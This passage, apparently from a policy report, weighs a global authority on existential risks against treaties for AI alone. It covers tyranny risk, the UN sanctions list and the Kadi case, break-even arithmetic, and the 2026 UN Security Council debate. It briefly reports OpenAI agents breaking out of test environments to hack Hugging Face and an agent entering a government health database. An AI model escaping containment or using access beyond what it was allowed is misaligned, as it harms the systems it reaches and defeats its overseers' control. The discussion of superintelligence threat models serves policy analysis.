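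Bostrom put a version of this reply to Caplan, suggesting that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan answered that modern communications make it very unlikely that the first country to achieve a breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to dominate the rest. His answer is plausible when the breakthrough is an idea, which can leak, but less so when the lead depends on owning most of the world's advanced chips. An authority that could inspect large training runs would make a secret bid for power harder, so it might reduce the total risk of tyranny. But its records of every chip and model would be valuable to anyone who captured the authority.

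The other reply is that a limited mandate does not create a world state. The specimen authority would have no army, could not tax individuals and would spend about $1 billion a year. It would leave every country in existence, which puts it closer to Caplan's 0.1% estimate than to his 25%. Events since 2008 also give little support to the idea that countries are gradually merging. Britain left the European Union, Caplan's main example, in 2020.

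Opponents doubt that the limits would hold. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that central power has grown in the United States, Canada and Australia despite their federal constitutions, especially during crises. The essay also argues that a world government in all but name could be more dangerous than an open one, because fewer people would notice it in time to object. If a world government became oppressive, nobody could emigrate, and if it alone held nuclear weapons, no other state could deter it from using them on a rebellious city.

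Those dangers apply mostly to a much stronger body than the one proposed. The essay praises the World Trade Organization for working without becoming a world government. However, an authority without an army can't coerce a nuclear power, so the limits that make it safe also reduce how much existential risk it can remove.

### The safeguards on a real case

Drafters usually propose five safeguards: a closed list of technologies, an expiry date, separate bodies for separate functions, review by a court, and a right to leave. The Security Council's list of suspected terrorists is a good test of all five because it shows how a global body used binding powers against named people at a time of fear.

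The scope of the list grew quickly. In 1999 the Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan. In December 2000 it added Osama bin Laden and his associates, and in January 2002 it extended the sanctions to such people anywhere in the world. It added Islamic State in 2015. Each step had a reasonable justification, but in little over two years a measure against one country's rulers had expanded to cover people in any country. Under the specimen mandate, members with two-thirds of the voting weight can add an activity to the annex. In the fear of late 2001, members would easily have reached that majority. Requiring national parliaments to ratify each addition would be a better check, because ratification would take time.

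The resolution of January 2002 also replaced the 12-month limit on the measures of December 2000 with a promise of review. The specimen mandate ends after 20 years unless members holding two-thirds of the voting weight renew it, so the members who had benefited most from the authority could extend it. Requiring every state to ratify the treaty again would make each state decide whether the authority should continue.

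The Council also failed to separate its functions. A committee of the Council's 15 members kept the list. One government proposed a name, and the committee added it unless another member objected within 48 hours. In October 2001 the committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United States accused of financing al-Qaida through a charity. Kadi denied it. Governments froze his assets without a hearing and without showing him the evidence, and he could appeal only to the committee that had listed him.

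Kadi sued in the European Union's courts, because the EU had copied the list into its own law. A lower court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review what the UN Security Council had required. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the EU's measure against Kadi, because he had had no chance to answer the accusations and no effective review by a court. But it left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. He won again in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in July 2013, because the EU had produced no evidence for the accusations. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after eleven years.

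The 2008 judgment affected the Council more than it affected Kadi's assets. Under pressure from it and similar cases, the Council created an independent Ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal from the list. At first, any committee member could still keep a name on the list. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to reject it or one of them refers the case to the full Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. The members have not agreed unanimously to reject a recommendation, and dozens of people have come off the list. But the office covers only this list, and the post was empty for almost a year after August 2017.

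The 2011 change worked because it reversed the default. Before it, one government could keep a person on the list by doing nothing. A drafter could reverse the default in clause 5 of the specimen too, so that an emergency suspension would end after 14 days unless the panel had shown its evidence to a judge. Without such a rule, a court that took even a year to rule would do so long after a 90-day suspension had ended.

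The case also supports Caplan's point about the value of having something outside an authority's control. Most of the pressure to create the Ombudsperson came from a court that the Council did not control. If an authority's own court could overrule all others, no outside court could apply that kind of pressure. The treaty should therefore let national and regional courts refuse to enforce a penalty against a person or company until they have seen the evidence. Some governments would abuse this by having obedient judges protect a violator, but the authority could still penalize the state itself.

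A right of exit would protect governments more than people. Youssef Nada, another businessman on the list, lived in Campione d'Italia, a 1.6-square-kilometre Italian enclave in Switzerland. When Switzerland enforced the travel ban, he could not leave the enclave for about six years. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2012, three years after the committee had removed his name. The specimen mandate lets a state leave on one year's notice. This is a good defence against tyranny but would do little to prevent extinction, because the government most in need of inspection could also leave, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. One compromise would let any state leave but keep inspectors at the sites it had already registered until the work there ended.

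### The break-even sum

We can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much risk of tyranny would be worth accepting. Ord's 2020 estimates for AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change add up to about 13.5% over a century. If the authority cut each of these risks by a fifth, it would remove 2.7 percentage points of existential risk. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the authority is worth having only if it adds less than 2.7 points of tyranny risk. If tyranny is half as bad, the limit is 5.4 points.

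In general, the limit is the total risk times the share the authority removes, divided by how bad tyranny is relative to extinction. The fifth is only an assumption, and the other inputs are also uncertain, so the table varies them one at a time.

| Change | Limit if tyranny is as bad as extinction | Limit if tyranny is half as bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Climate risk ten times lower | 2.7 | 5.4 |
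| Nuclear risk ten times higher | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| AI risk ten times lower | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| The authority has no effect on AI | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| It cuts every risk by 2% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| It cuts every risk by half | 6.8 | 13.5 |

The nuclear and climate estimates hardly affect the answer. About three-quarters of the benefit comes from reducing AI risk, so someone who thinks that Ord greatly overestimates that risk, or that the authority couldn't control AI developers, should accept far less risk of tyranny. The share of risk that the authority removes affects the answer even more. An office that only gave advice might achieve the 2% cut, but it would have very little power for a tyrant to use.

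People will disagree about how bad tyranny is, partly because the word covers different outcomes. Ord, quoted in an older version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future. If those chances survive, it is a "dark age". Caplan's regime, which lasts 1,000 years or more, could be either. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future might consider a dark age a tenth as bad as extinction, which would raise the limit to 27 points. Someone who thinks about life under such a regime might consider it twice as bad, which would lower the limit to about 1.4.

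The hardest input to estimate is how much the authority would add to the risk of tyranny. For a full world government, Caplan's rough figures put that risk over 1,000 years at 25% with one country and 0.1% with at least as many countries as today, a difference of 24.9 points. Spread evenly over ten centuries, that is about 2.5 points per century, close to the 2.7-point benefit. The match is a coincidence, but someone who accepted Ord's figures, Caplan's figures and the one-fifth cut would have no clear reason to choose or reject a world government.

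The all-risk authority would be much weaker than a world government, but suppose it has a 10% chance of becoming one early in the century. If the 24.9 points of tyranny risk from a world government were spread evenly over time, the authority would add about 0.25 points, roughly an eleventh of its benefit. But the danger might be greatest soon after unification, while the institutions were new. If all 24.9 points fell within the first century, the authority would add about 2.5 points, which would cancel nearly all of its benefit. Readers who agree on everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about when a world government is most likely to become tyrannical.

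The Cato Institute essay assumes a higher rate of failure, with a 1% chance each year that a democratic world government becomes a dictatorship. Over a century, that adds up to a 63% chance of dictatorship. The essay gives the figure as 37%, which is actually the chance that the democracy survives. Most dictatorships end, but at that rate the benefit would disappear if only one in 23 became permanent.

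An authority could also lower the risk of tyranny by stopping a company or a state from using AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours estimates the risk of lasting totalitarianism from all causes at 0.3% per century. If that is right, cutting the risk by a fifth would lower it by only 0.06 percentage points. If the risk is instead 10%, the same cut would lower it by 2 points, which would offset most of even the pessimistic 2.5.

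*Singleton* points out that a safeguard changes the decision only if the authority would be too dangerous without it and safe enough with it. With a benefit of 2.7 points, rules that cut the added tyranny risk from 4 points to 2 would make the authority worth having. Rules that cut it from 2 points to 1 would not change the decision, but they would still remove one point of existential risk, more than a third of the authority's benefit in the base case.

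Drafters can make the same calculation for each power separately. Suppose that inspection and licensing would cut the four risks by a fifth, and that adding an army would cut them by half. The army would then be worth creating only if it added less tyranny risk than the further 4.1 percentage points of risk it removed. That would be hard to show for a force strong enough to defeat the United States or China.

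## How the mandate compares with treaties for AI alone

About three-quarters of the benefit in the break-even calculation came from AI, so a drafter could drop the other risks and write a treaty that covers only advanced AI. Several such designs exist, some far more detailed than anything available for an all-risk authority. The mildest would have states share research, and the strictest would ban training runs much smaller than the one that produced GPT-4 in 2023.

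### Four institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible tasks among four bodies, and much of the later work starts from it. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence, as the UN's climate panel does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to the technology. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would bring together researchers and computing power.

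Only the second body would oblige states to do much, and Ho and colleagues left open how much. Under the lightest option, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. Under a stricter one, the organisation would review each country's regulations, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. Under the strictest, inspectors would visit large data centres. Ho and colleagues set no thresholds or penalties, and they warned that states would find it harder to agree on more intrusive checks. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI that resembles the first body, which would require the least of governments.

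### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops the middle level into a full scheme. An International AI Organization would examine a country's laws and regulators and certify the country, not its companies. National regulators would still deal with the developers, so companies would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would steal their secrets. Governments without the necessary staff could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them.

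The penalty for failing is the loss of markets. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them specialised chips. After some lead time, a country might have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Violators would then be punished unless governments agreed to spare them, whereas punishment normally requires governments to act together.

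In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the scheme, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major states could found the organisation and use their trade rules to draw in the rest. The full report recommends agreeing on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit.

The import ban has become harder to apply since 2023, because companies now use AI to write software, design products and answer customers. A strict reading of the ban would cover almost everything an uncertified country sells. A ban on AI services and chips alone would be easier to enforce, but even that could start another trade war if the uncertified country were the United States or China. The scheme also leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expected arms control to be slower and wanted civilian rules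 first.

### A convention with four tiers

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a design closer to the climate treaties. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a convention that sets aims for sharing AI's benefits, limiting its risks and making decisions fairly. Separate protocols would then contain the binding rules. The first would deal with public safety and sort AI systems into four tiers:

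- negligible risk, with no common rules
- manageable risk, which requires a licence under global standards
- tolerable risk, which only an international joint laboratory may develop and run
- unacceptable risk, which nobody may develop until better safeguards exist.

States would have to keep unacceptable systems out of their territory and open the relevant facilities to monitoring. A political council would set the tiers and decide on sanctions. A scientific commission would advise the council, an agency would set standards and check compliance, and another body would judge disputes. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, though it should eventually apply everywhere.

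The text puts no numbers on the tiers, but it mentions a precedent from nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. If the council applied that figure to existential catastrophe, its limit would be ten times looser than the specimen mandate's 1 in 10,000 per decade. Ord's estimate for AI, spread evenly over the century, is about 1 in 1,000 a year for all developers together, which is ten times even the looser limit.

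Nobody can yet measure a model's risk that precisely. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate. If the commission's experts gave estimates of a model's yearly risk ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the council would treat it as 1 in 1,000. Much would then depend on who decided which estimates were reasonable, so developers and their critics would both compete for seats on the commission.

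### A platform under the United Nations

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is the best guide to a design that Chinese institutions might support. The conference is based in Beijing, and the report's contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several state research bodies. The report's two leaders were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also one of Trager's co-authors.

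The General Assembly would mandate a new platform to coordinate the UN's scattered work on AI, set standards and exercise some oversight. Binding duties would come later, through conventions. In an emergency, countries would follow joint procedures for suspending risky experiments, halting the use of a model or freezing financial flows. The main penalty would be damage to a country's reputation after regular reviews of its compliance. Every UN member could take part, with lighter duties for poorer countries. The report gives no thresholds for compute or risk.

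The report also criticises export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum. The strictest AI-only designs depend on chip controls, and Trager's scheme would use them to make countries join. A drafter who wants China's signature may therefore need a rule that restricts chips in every country, including the United States, instead of one that lets some countries withhold them from others.

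### A halt led by two governments

Other authors want to stop the most dangerous work. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium based on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a treaty requiring oversight of any development above a compute threshold.

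*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. Countries would first pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states, and finally develop a science of AI that people can control. One of the plan's conditions is that AI systems must not improve other AI systems. Readers who objected that this would catch too much were told that the rule covers only "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. One reader pointed out that this still includes nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. The plan also relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians, which would be difficult to arrange in China.

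The most complete text of a treaty for AI alone is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. It has 15 articles with commentary and defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce such an AI, the agreement sets low limits on training.

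| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical AI |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |

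By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations in training. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size could do little forbidden work. States would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and start monitoring it.

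The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods would soon make a limit on chips alone ineffective. States would ban work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and inspectors would allow only approved techniques in monitored runs. Officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But they concede a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might go undetected.

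A council of the United States and China, at least at first, would govern the agreement by consensus. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, as under the chemical weapons treaty, and the host would have 24 hours to give access. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. A state accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. Penalties would range from extra monitoring and the surrender of chips to sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities.

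Because the council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, either power could block an inspection of its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort and by letting any member act alone on credible evidence, subject to later review. Between two nuclear powers, the final safeguard is then the threat of an attack, as it is under the Security Council's veto.

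Leaving would have more serious consequences than leaving most treaties. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face strikes if it later tried to build superintelligence. North Korea, by contrast, faced sanctions after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty but kept its reactors.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how the agreement could be reached in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each tracked its own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials, notify each other of large training runs and test inspection methods together. Binding limits would come last. *Article III* of a related draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It gives similar powers to a standing agency called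 ISIA.

### Side by side

The specimen mandate sits between these designs. It is wider than any of them, but on AI it is much weaker than MIRI's draft.

| | Specimen mandate | Trager's certification | CIGI's safety protocol | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, with four fields to negotiate | Structure agreed six months after a summit | Core group first | Two governments first, then 120 days to register chips |
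| Depth of obligation on AI | Licence above 10²⁶ operations | Minimum national standards | Licence, joint laboratory or ban, by tier | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, plus limits on research |
| Verification | International inspectors | Review of national regulators | Monitoring of countries and firms | On-site inspectors, chip tracking and spies |
| States needed | Nearly all for pathogens, nine for warheads | A few large markets | A core group, eventually all | The United States and China, then nearly all |
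| Who holds power | Members by weighted vote, and an expert panel | Mostly national governments | A council and its laboratory | Two governments |
| AI and biology | Covers both | Only through AI standards | Covers AI-aided pathogens, but not laboratories | Limits new models, but not laboratories |
| AI and nuclear weapons | Limits warheads, but not AI in command systems | Excludes military AI | Possible later protocol | Limits training, but not military use of existing models |

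The AI-only designs could start sooner, mainly because they need fewer governments at first. The United States and China could begin MIRI's first stage on their own, but they could not finish without other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause might last a couple of years before a third country caught up.

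A treaty that covers only AI can still concentrate power in a few governments. The specimen authority covers five activities, but it has no army, and the United States and China together hold just under a third of the votes. MIRI's council covers one technology, but it could amend the agreement for every member with the consent of two governments. It could also authorise strikes, track chips worldwide and have researchers questioned. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse such powers, but answer that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling superintelligence. That is a good reason to want public control over AI, but it doesn't explain why the other 191 UN members should have no vote. A larger council would be slower, though, and each new member would bring another veto.

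Trager's scheme concentrates the least power but may also be the least effective at preventing harm. It could raise safety standards among ordinary commercial developers, but it would provide no way to deal with a government that built a dangerous system for its own army.

### Where AI meets biology and nuclear weapons

An AI-only treaty can reduce biological risk by keeping models from helping people make pathogens. It can't stop someone who already has the knowledge or gets it from a freely available model. Controls on materials such as synthetic DNA are the other barrier, and none of the three AI-only designs in the table includes them.

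Compute limits also fit biology poorly. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. The specimen mandate has no such lower threshold. MIRI's draft would require the inspectors' approval for a biological model of that size, but not for one trained with less than 10²² operations. MIRI's exception for medical AI would need careful wording, because a model that designs harmless viruses for gene therapy might also help design harmful ones.

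With nuclear weapons, the danger comes more from how armed forces use AI than from how developers train it. According to Global Challenges Foundation's *AI in military decision-making* (2025), AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence by weakening a country's confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike, opening command systems to cyberattack, and making false alarms more likely. A model that is legal under MIRI's draft could do all three. The specimen's limit of 1,000 warheads would not help much either, because a false alarm could start a war even with far fewer.

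Governments can deal with this overlap without a new institution. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't provide for inspections or cover early-warning software, but an AI-only treaty could include a clause on both. The biological overlap needs more extensive arrangements, because AI inspectors lack the expertise to oversee DNA suppliers and laboratories.

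### The case against any global AI regulator

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects both kinds of body. Adam Thierer set out its case in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He argues that many countries would never give up advanced AI while their adversaries were developing it, so a ban or pause would restrain only those that obeyed. In his view, a global regulator would therefore be unlikely to work, and the surveillance and force needed to make it work would themselves be dangerous. He wants governments to keep talking, reach agreements on specific malicious uses, and rely on professional standards and other informal rules, while the United States makes sure it matches its rivals' capabilities.

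The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own, which is good evidence for this view. MIRI's provision for strikes also supports Thierer's warning about force, since an attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

Supporters of a treaty reply that rivals have accepted limits when they could check on each other. Scher and colleagues point to the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The second example is less encouraging, because Japan withdrew and the limits lapsed in 1936. Still, both treaties restrained weapons that governments considered vital, which is more than one would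 expect from Thierer's argument.

The deeper disagreement is about what a country gains by winning the AI race. If the leader gets a lasting military advantage, each country has a reason to cheat, and Thierer is probably right. MIRI believes the winner would lose control of its own system and die with everyone else. A government that believed this would have little reason to race, whatever its rivals did. Informal rules seem sufficient if neither danger is serious, but they can't stop a developer that refuses to follow them.

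Thierer's objection is strongest against MIRI's draft and the specimen mandate, because both need rivals to accept outside control over vital technology. It is much weaker against Trager's scheme, in which national regulators do the work and governments enforce the rules through their own trade laws. Adding warheads to an AI treaty would give the great powers a second vital interest to protect, so the objection is stronger against an all-risk authority than against an AI-only treaty.

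### What the other risks add

We can use Ord's 2020 estimates to calculate how much existential risk each subject adds, again assuming that a treaty cuts every risk it covers by a fifth.

| Scope | Risk removed over a century | Gain from the last addition |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 2.00 points | 2.00 points |
| AI and engineered pandemics | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| With nuclear war as well | 2.69 | 0.02 |
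| With climate change as well | 2.71 | 0.02 |

Pandemics account for about 94% of what the wider scope adds. Nuclear war and climate change together contribute 0.04 points. On these figures, adding nuclear weapons to a treaty on AI and pandemics would do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of agreement by even 1%, say from 50% to 49.5%. If nuclear risk were ten times higher than Ord thought, adding them would be worthwhile unless it lowered that chance by more than about 7%.

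How much a treaty reduces AI risk matters more than how many risks it covers. An AI-only treaty that cut AI risk by 27% would match an all-risk authority that cut every risk by 20%. A halt that halved AI risk would remove 5 percentage points, nearly twice as much as the authority. Nobody knows whether MIRI's draft treaty would achieve that, and it could achieve nothing if a secret project succeeded.

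The table also overstates the advantage of an all-risk authority. The 0.67 points come from reducing pandemic risk, and a separate treaty on pathogens could do the same. Only the part of that reduction that separate treaties could not achieve is a reason to prefer a single body.

### Deaths short of extinction

Nuclear war and climate change can be serious problems despite their tiny figures in the table, because Ord counted only permanent ruin. A war that killed a billion people, or decades of heat and hunger, would not count if humanity eventually recovered.

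The result is different when counting expected deaths among people alive today. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 4%. Cutting that chance by a fifth would lower it by 0.8 percentage points and save at least 6.4 million lives on average in a world of 8 billion people. The same cut to Ord's figure for nuclear war would save only 1.6 million, even if every existential catastrophe killed everyone.

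On Ord's figures, the AI rules would save 160 million lives, still far more than the nuclear rules. But if Ord overestimated AI risk tenfold, the AI rules would save 16 million, and the nuclear rules would save at least 40% as many. If only existential risk counted, the nuclear rules would be worth 10% as much as the AI rules. Someone who cares mainly about people now living and doubts the larger estimates of AI risk therefore has a much better reason to include nuclear weapons than the table suggests. That person should probably also want the mandate to cover global catastrophic risk, since a mandate limited to existential risk would leave out most of the deaths.

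### When a wider scope weakens the AI rules

The wider scope adds about 0.7 points if it leaves the AI rules intact. Three kinds of damage could cancel that gain:

- Weaker rules. The gain disappears if bargaining over other subjects reduces the cut in AI risk from 20% to below 13%.
- A lower chance of agreement. The all-risk treaty has to be at least 74% as likely to succeed as the AI-only one. If the AI-only treaty has a 40% chance, the wider one needs about 30%.
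- Delay. If AI risk is spread evenly over a century, the wider treaty could arrive 26 years later and still break even. If it all falls within the next 20 years, a delay of between six and seven years is enough to cancel the gain.

Delay is the most worrying of these because AI is changing faster than the other subjects. The Kyoto Protocol took almost ten years to enter into force after talks began, and it covered only climate change. Scher and colleagues add that a late treaty would have to be harsher. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe or do much of AI research by itself, governments must control how people use it as well as how they train the next one.

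A wider scope could strengthen the AI rules in other circumstances. Many countries have no frontier developers and little reason to spend money on monitoring data centres, but they want vaccines, outbreak warnings and help with food after a disaster. A treaty that offered those things might persuade them to register chips and refuse to host developers fleeing stricter rules elsewhere. This would matter most after the United States and China had signed, when the remaining problem would be to stop developers from training AI in other countries.

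The overlap between AI and biological risks is another reason to add pathogens to the mandate. Suppose that half the risk from engineered pandemics comes from people who would need AI's help, and that AI rules would cut this half by a fifth, or 0.33 points. Suppose also that controls on laboratories and DNA would, on their own, cut each half by a fifth. If the only AI-aided attackers these controls stopped were those the AI rules already stop, the controls would add 0.33 points, all from the other half of the risk. If they worked independently of the AI rules, they would also stop a fifth of the AI-aided attackers whom the rules had missed, and would add 0.60 points. A drafter should therefore choose biological controls that still work when the AI rules fail, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

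These arguments favour a biological protocol alongside an AI treaty, with shared information but a separate vote. Negotiators could then finish whichever text was ready first. On Ord's figures, delaying an agreed limit on AI training until negotiators had settled the number of warheads would do more harm than including nuclear weapons could prevent.

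## Whether governments and the public would agree to it

By November 2026, 32 states had backed a call for the UN to explore a new institution for frontier AI. No comparable group had asked for an authority over every existential risk, and the United States had rejected even the narrower idea. Whoever drafts the proposal can get around some refusals by choosing a different legal route, since each route needs different governments to agree.

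### Four legal routes

| Route | Consent needed | Whom it binds | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the UN Charter | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Every UN member | Enlarging the Security Council, 1965 |
| New treaty | Each state that joins | Only those states | International Criminal Court, 2002 |
| Security Council decision | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Every UN member | Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, 1993 |
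| Club of willing states | The founders | Members, and outsiders only through pressure | Financial Action Task Force, 1989 |

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, 129 of the 193 members can adopt an amendment in the General Assembly. It takes effect once two-thirds of the members have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call a conference to review the whole Charter. No permanent member can veto the conference, but its proposals need the same ratifications as any other amendment. In 1955 the Assembly decided in principle to hold a review conference, but it has never set a date.

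The permanent members of the UN Security Council have ratified a change they didn't initially support. When the General Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15, France and the Soviet Union voted against and the United States and Britain abstained, yet all five permanent members had ratified the change by August 1965. That amendment didn't affect their vetoes, however, and it would be much harder to get them to accept an authority that could overrule them. Even if each had an independent 80% chance of ratifying, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

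States can set up a new body by treaty without anyone else's permission, and they can start without the great powers. In 1998, 120 states adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court, which began work four years later without the United States, China, Russia or India. Drafters can instead require certain important countries to ratify a treaty before it takes effect, but this gives each of those countries a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Approving a treaty takes 67 votes if all 100 senators are present, so 34 senators can block it, and the 34 from the least populous states represent about 7% of Americans.

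The Security Council is the fastest route. It set up the Yugoslavia tribunal by resolution, without a treaty that states had to ratify, and could probably create an AI inspectorate the same way. However, any permanent member could veto the resolution.

A club of countries is the easiest kind of body to start. The G7, a group of rich countries, created the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but banks treat the countries on its warning lists as risky, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to following its standards. A club of countries that make or buy advanced chips could use similar pressure. Most of the countries under pressure would have had no vote on the rules, which is a serious objection to a body meant to act on behalf of all humanity.

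### The Security Council debates AI

On 23 September 2026, France held a UN Security Council meeting on frontier AI during its month as Council president. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

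France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the UN Security Council's remit. If the other members accepted that argument, the Council could issue binding orders on AI. It is unlikely to do so soon, because the United States is opposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in the debate that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He had told the Council almost the same thing a year earlier, in remarks quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, so the US position looks like settled policy.

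China's position is more open but unclear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also gave a speech accusing "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", and dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'* presents the speech as aimed at Washington. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, a position that would still allow it to refuse inspectors.

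Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls and all talks to proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. Consensus would in effect give every participant a veto. Britain and France supported stronger rules, so the five permanent members were divided even over a body for AI alone.

### A call for an institution

Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and to give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states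 when a model crosses a capability threshold.

That institution would reach the third of the five levels in the ladder of powers and could not license a training run or punish anyone. The signatories agreed only to explore the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text sets no thresholds and is not binding.

The first 22 signatories represented 20 states and the European Commission. By 20 November the total had risen to 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Those states make up about a sixth of the UN's members. They are a varied group, with Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and South Africa among the first to sign. None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among the first signatories, so the institution would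 have begun without the United States and China.

### Washington and Beijing

On 14 September, before he met President Xi, President Trump called warnings that AI threatens humanity a hoax, according to Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*. Eight days later he told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" and that whoever wins the race in AI wins.

Even so, after their summit in Washington that week, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, to meet by November, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would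 be serious enough to report. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

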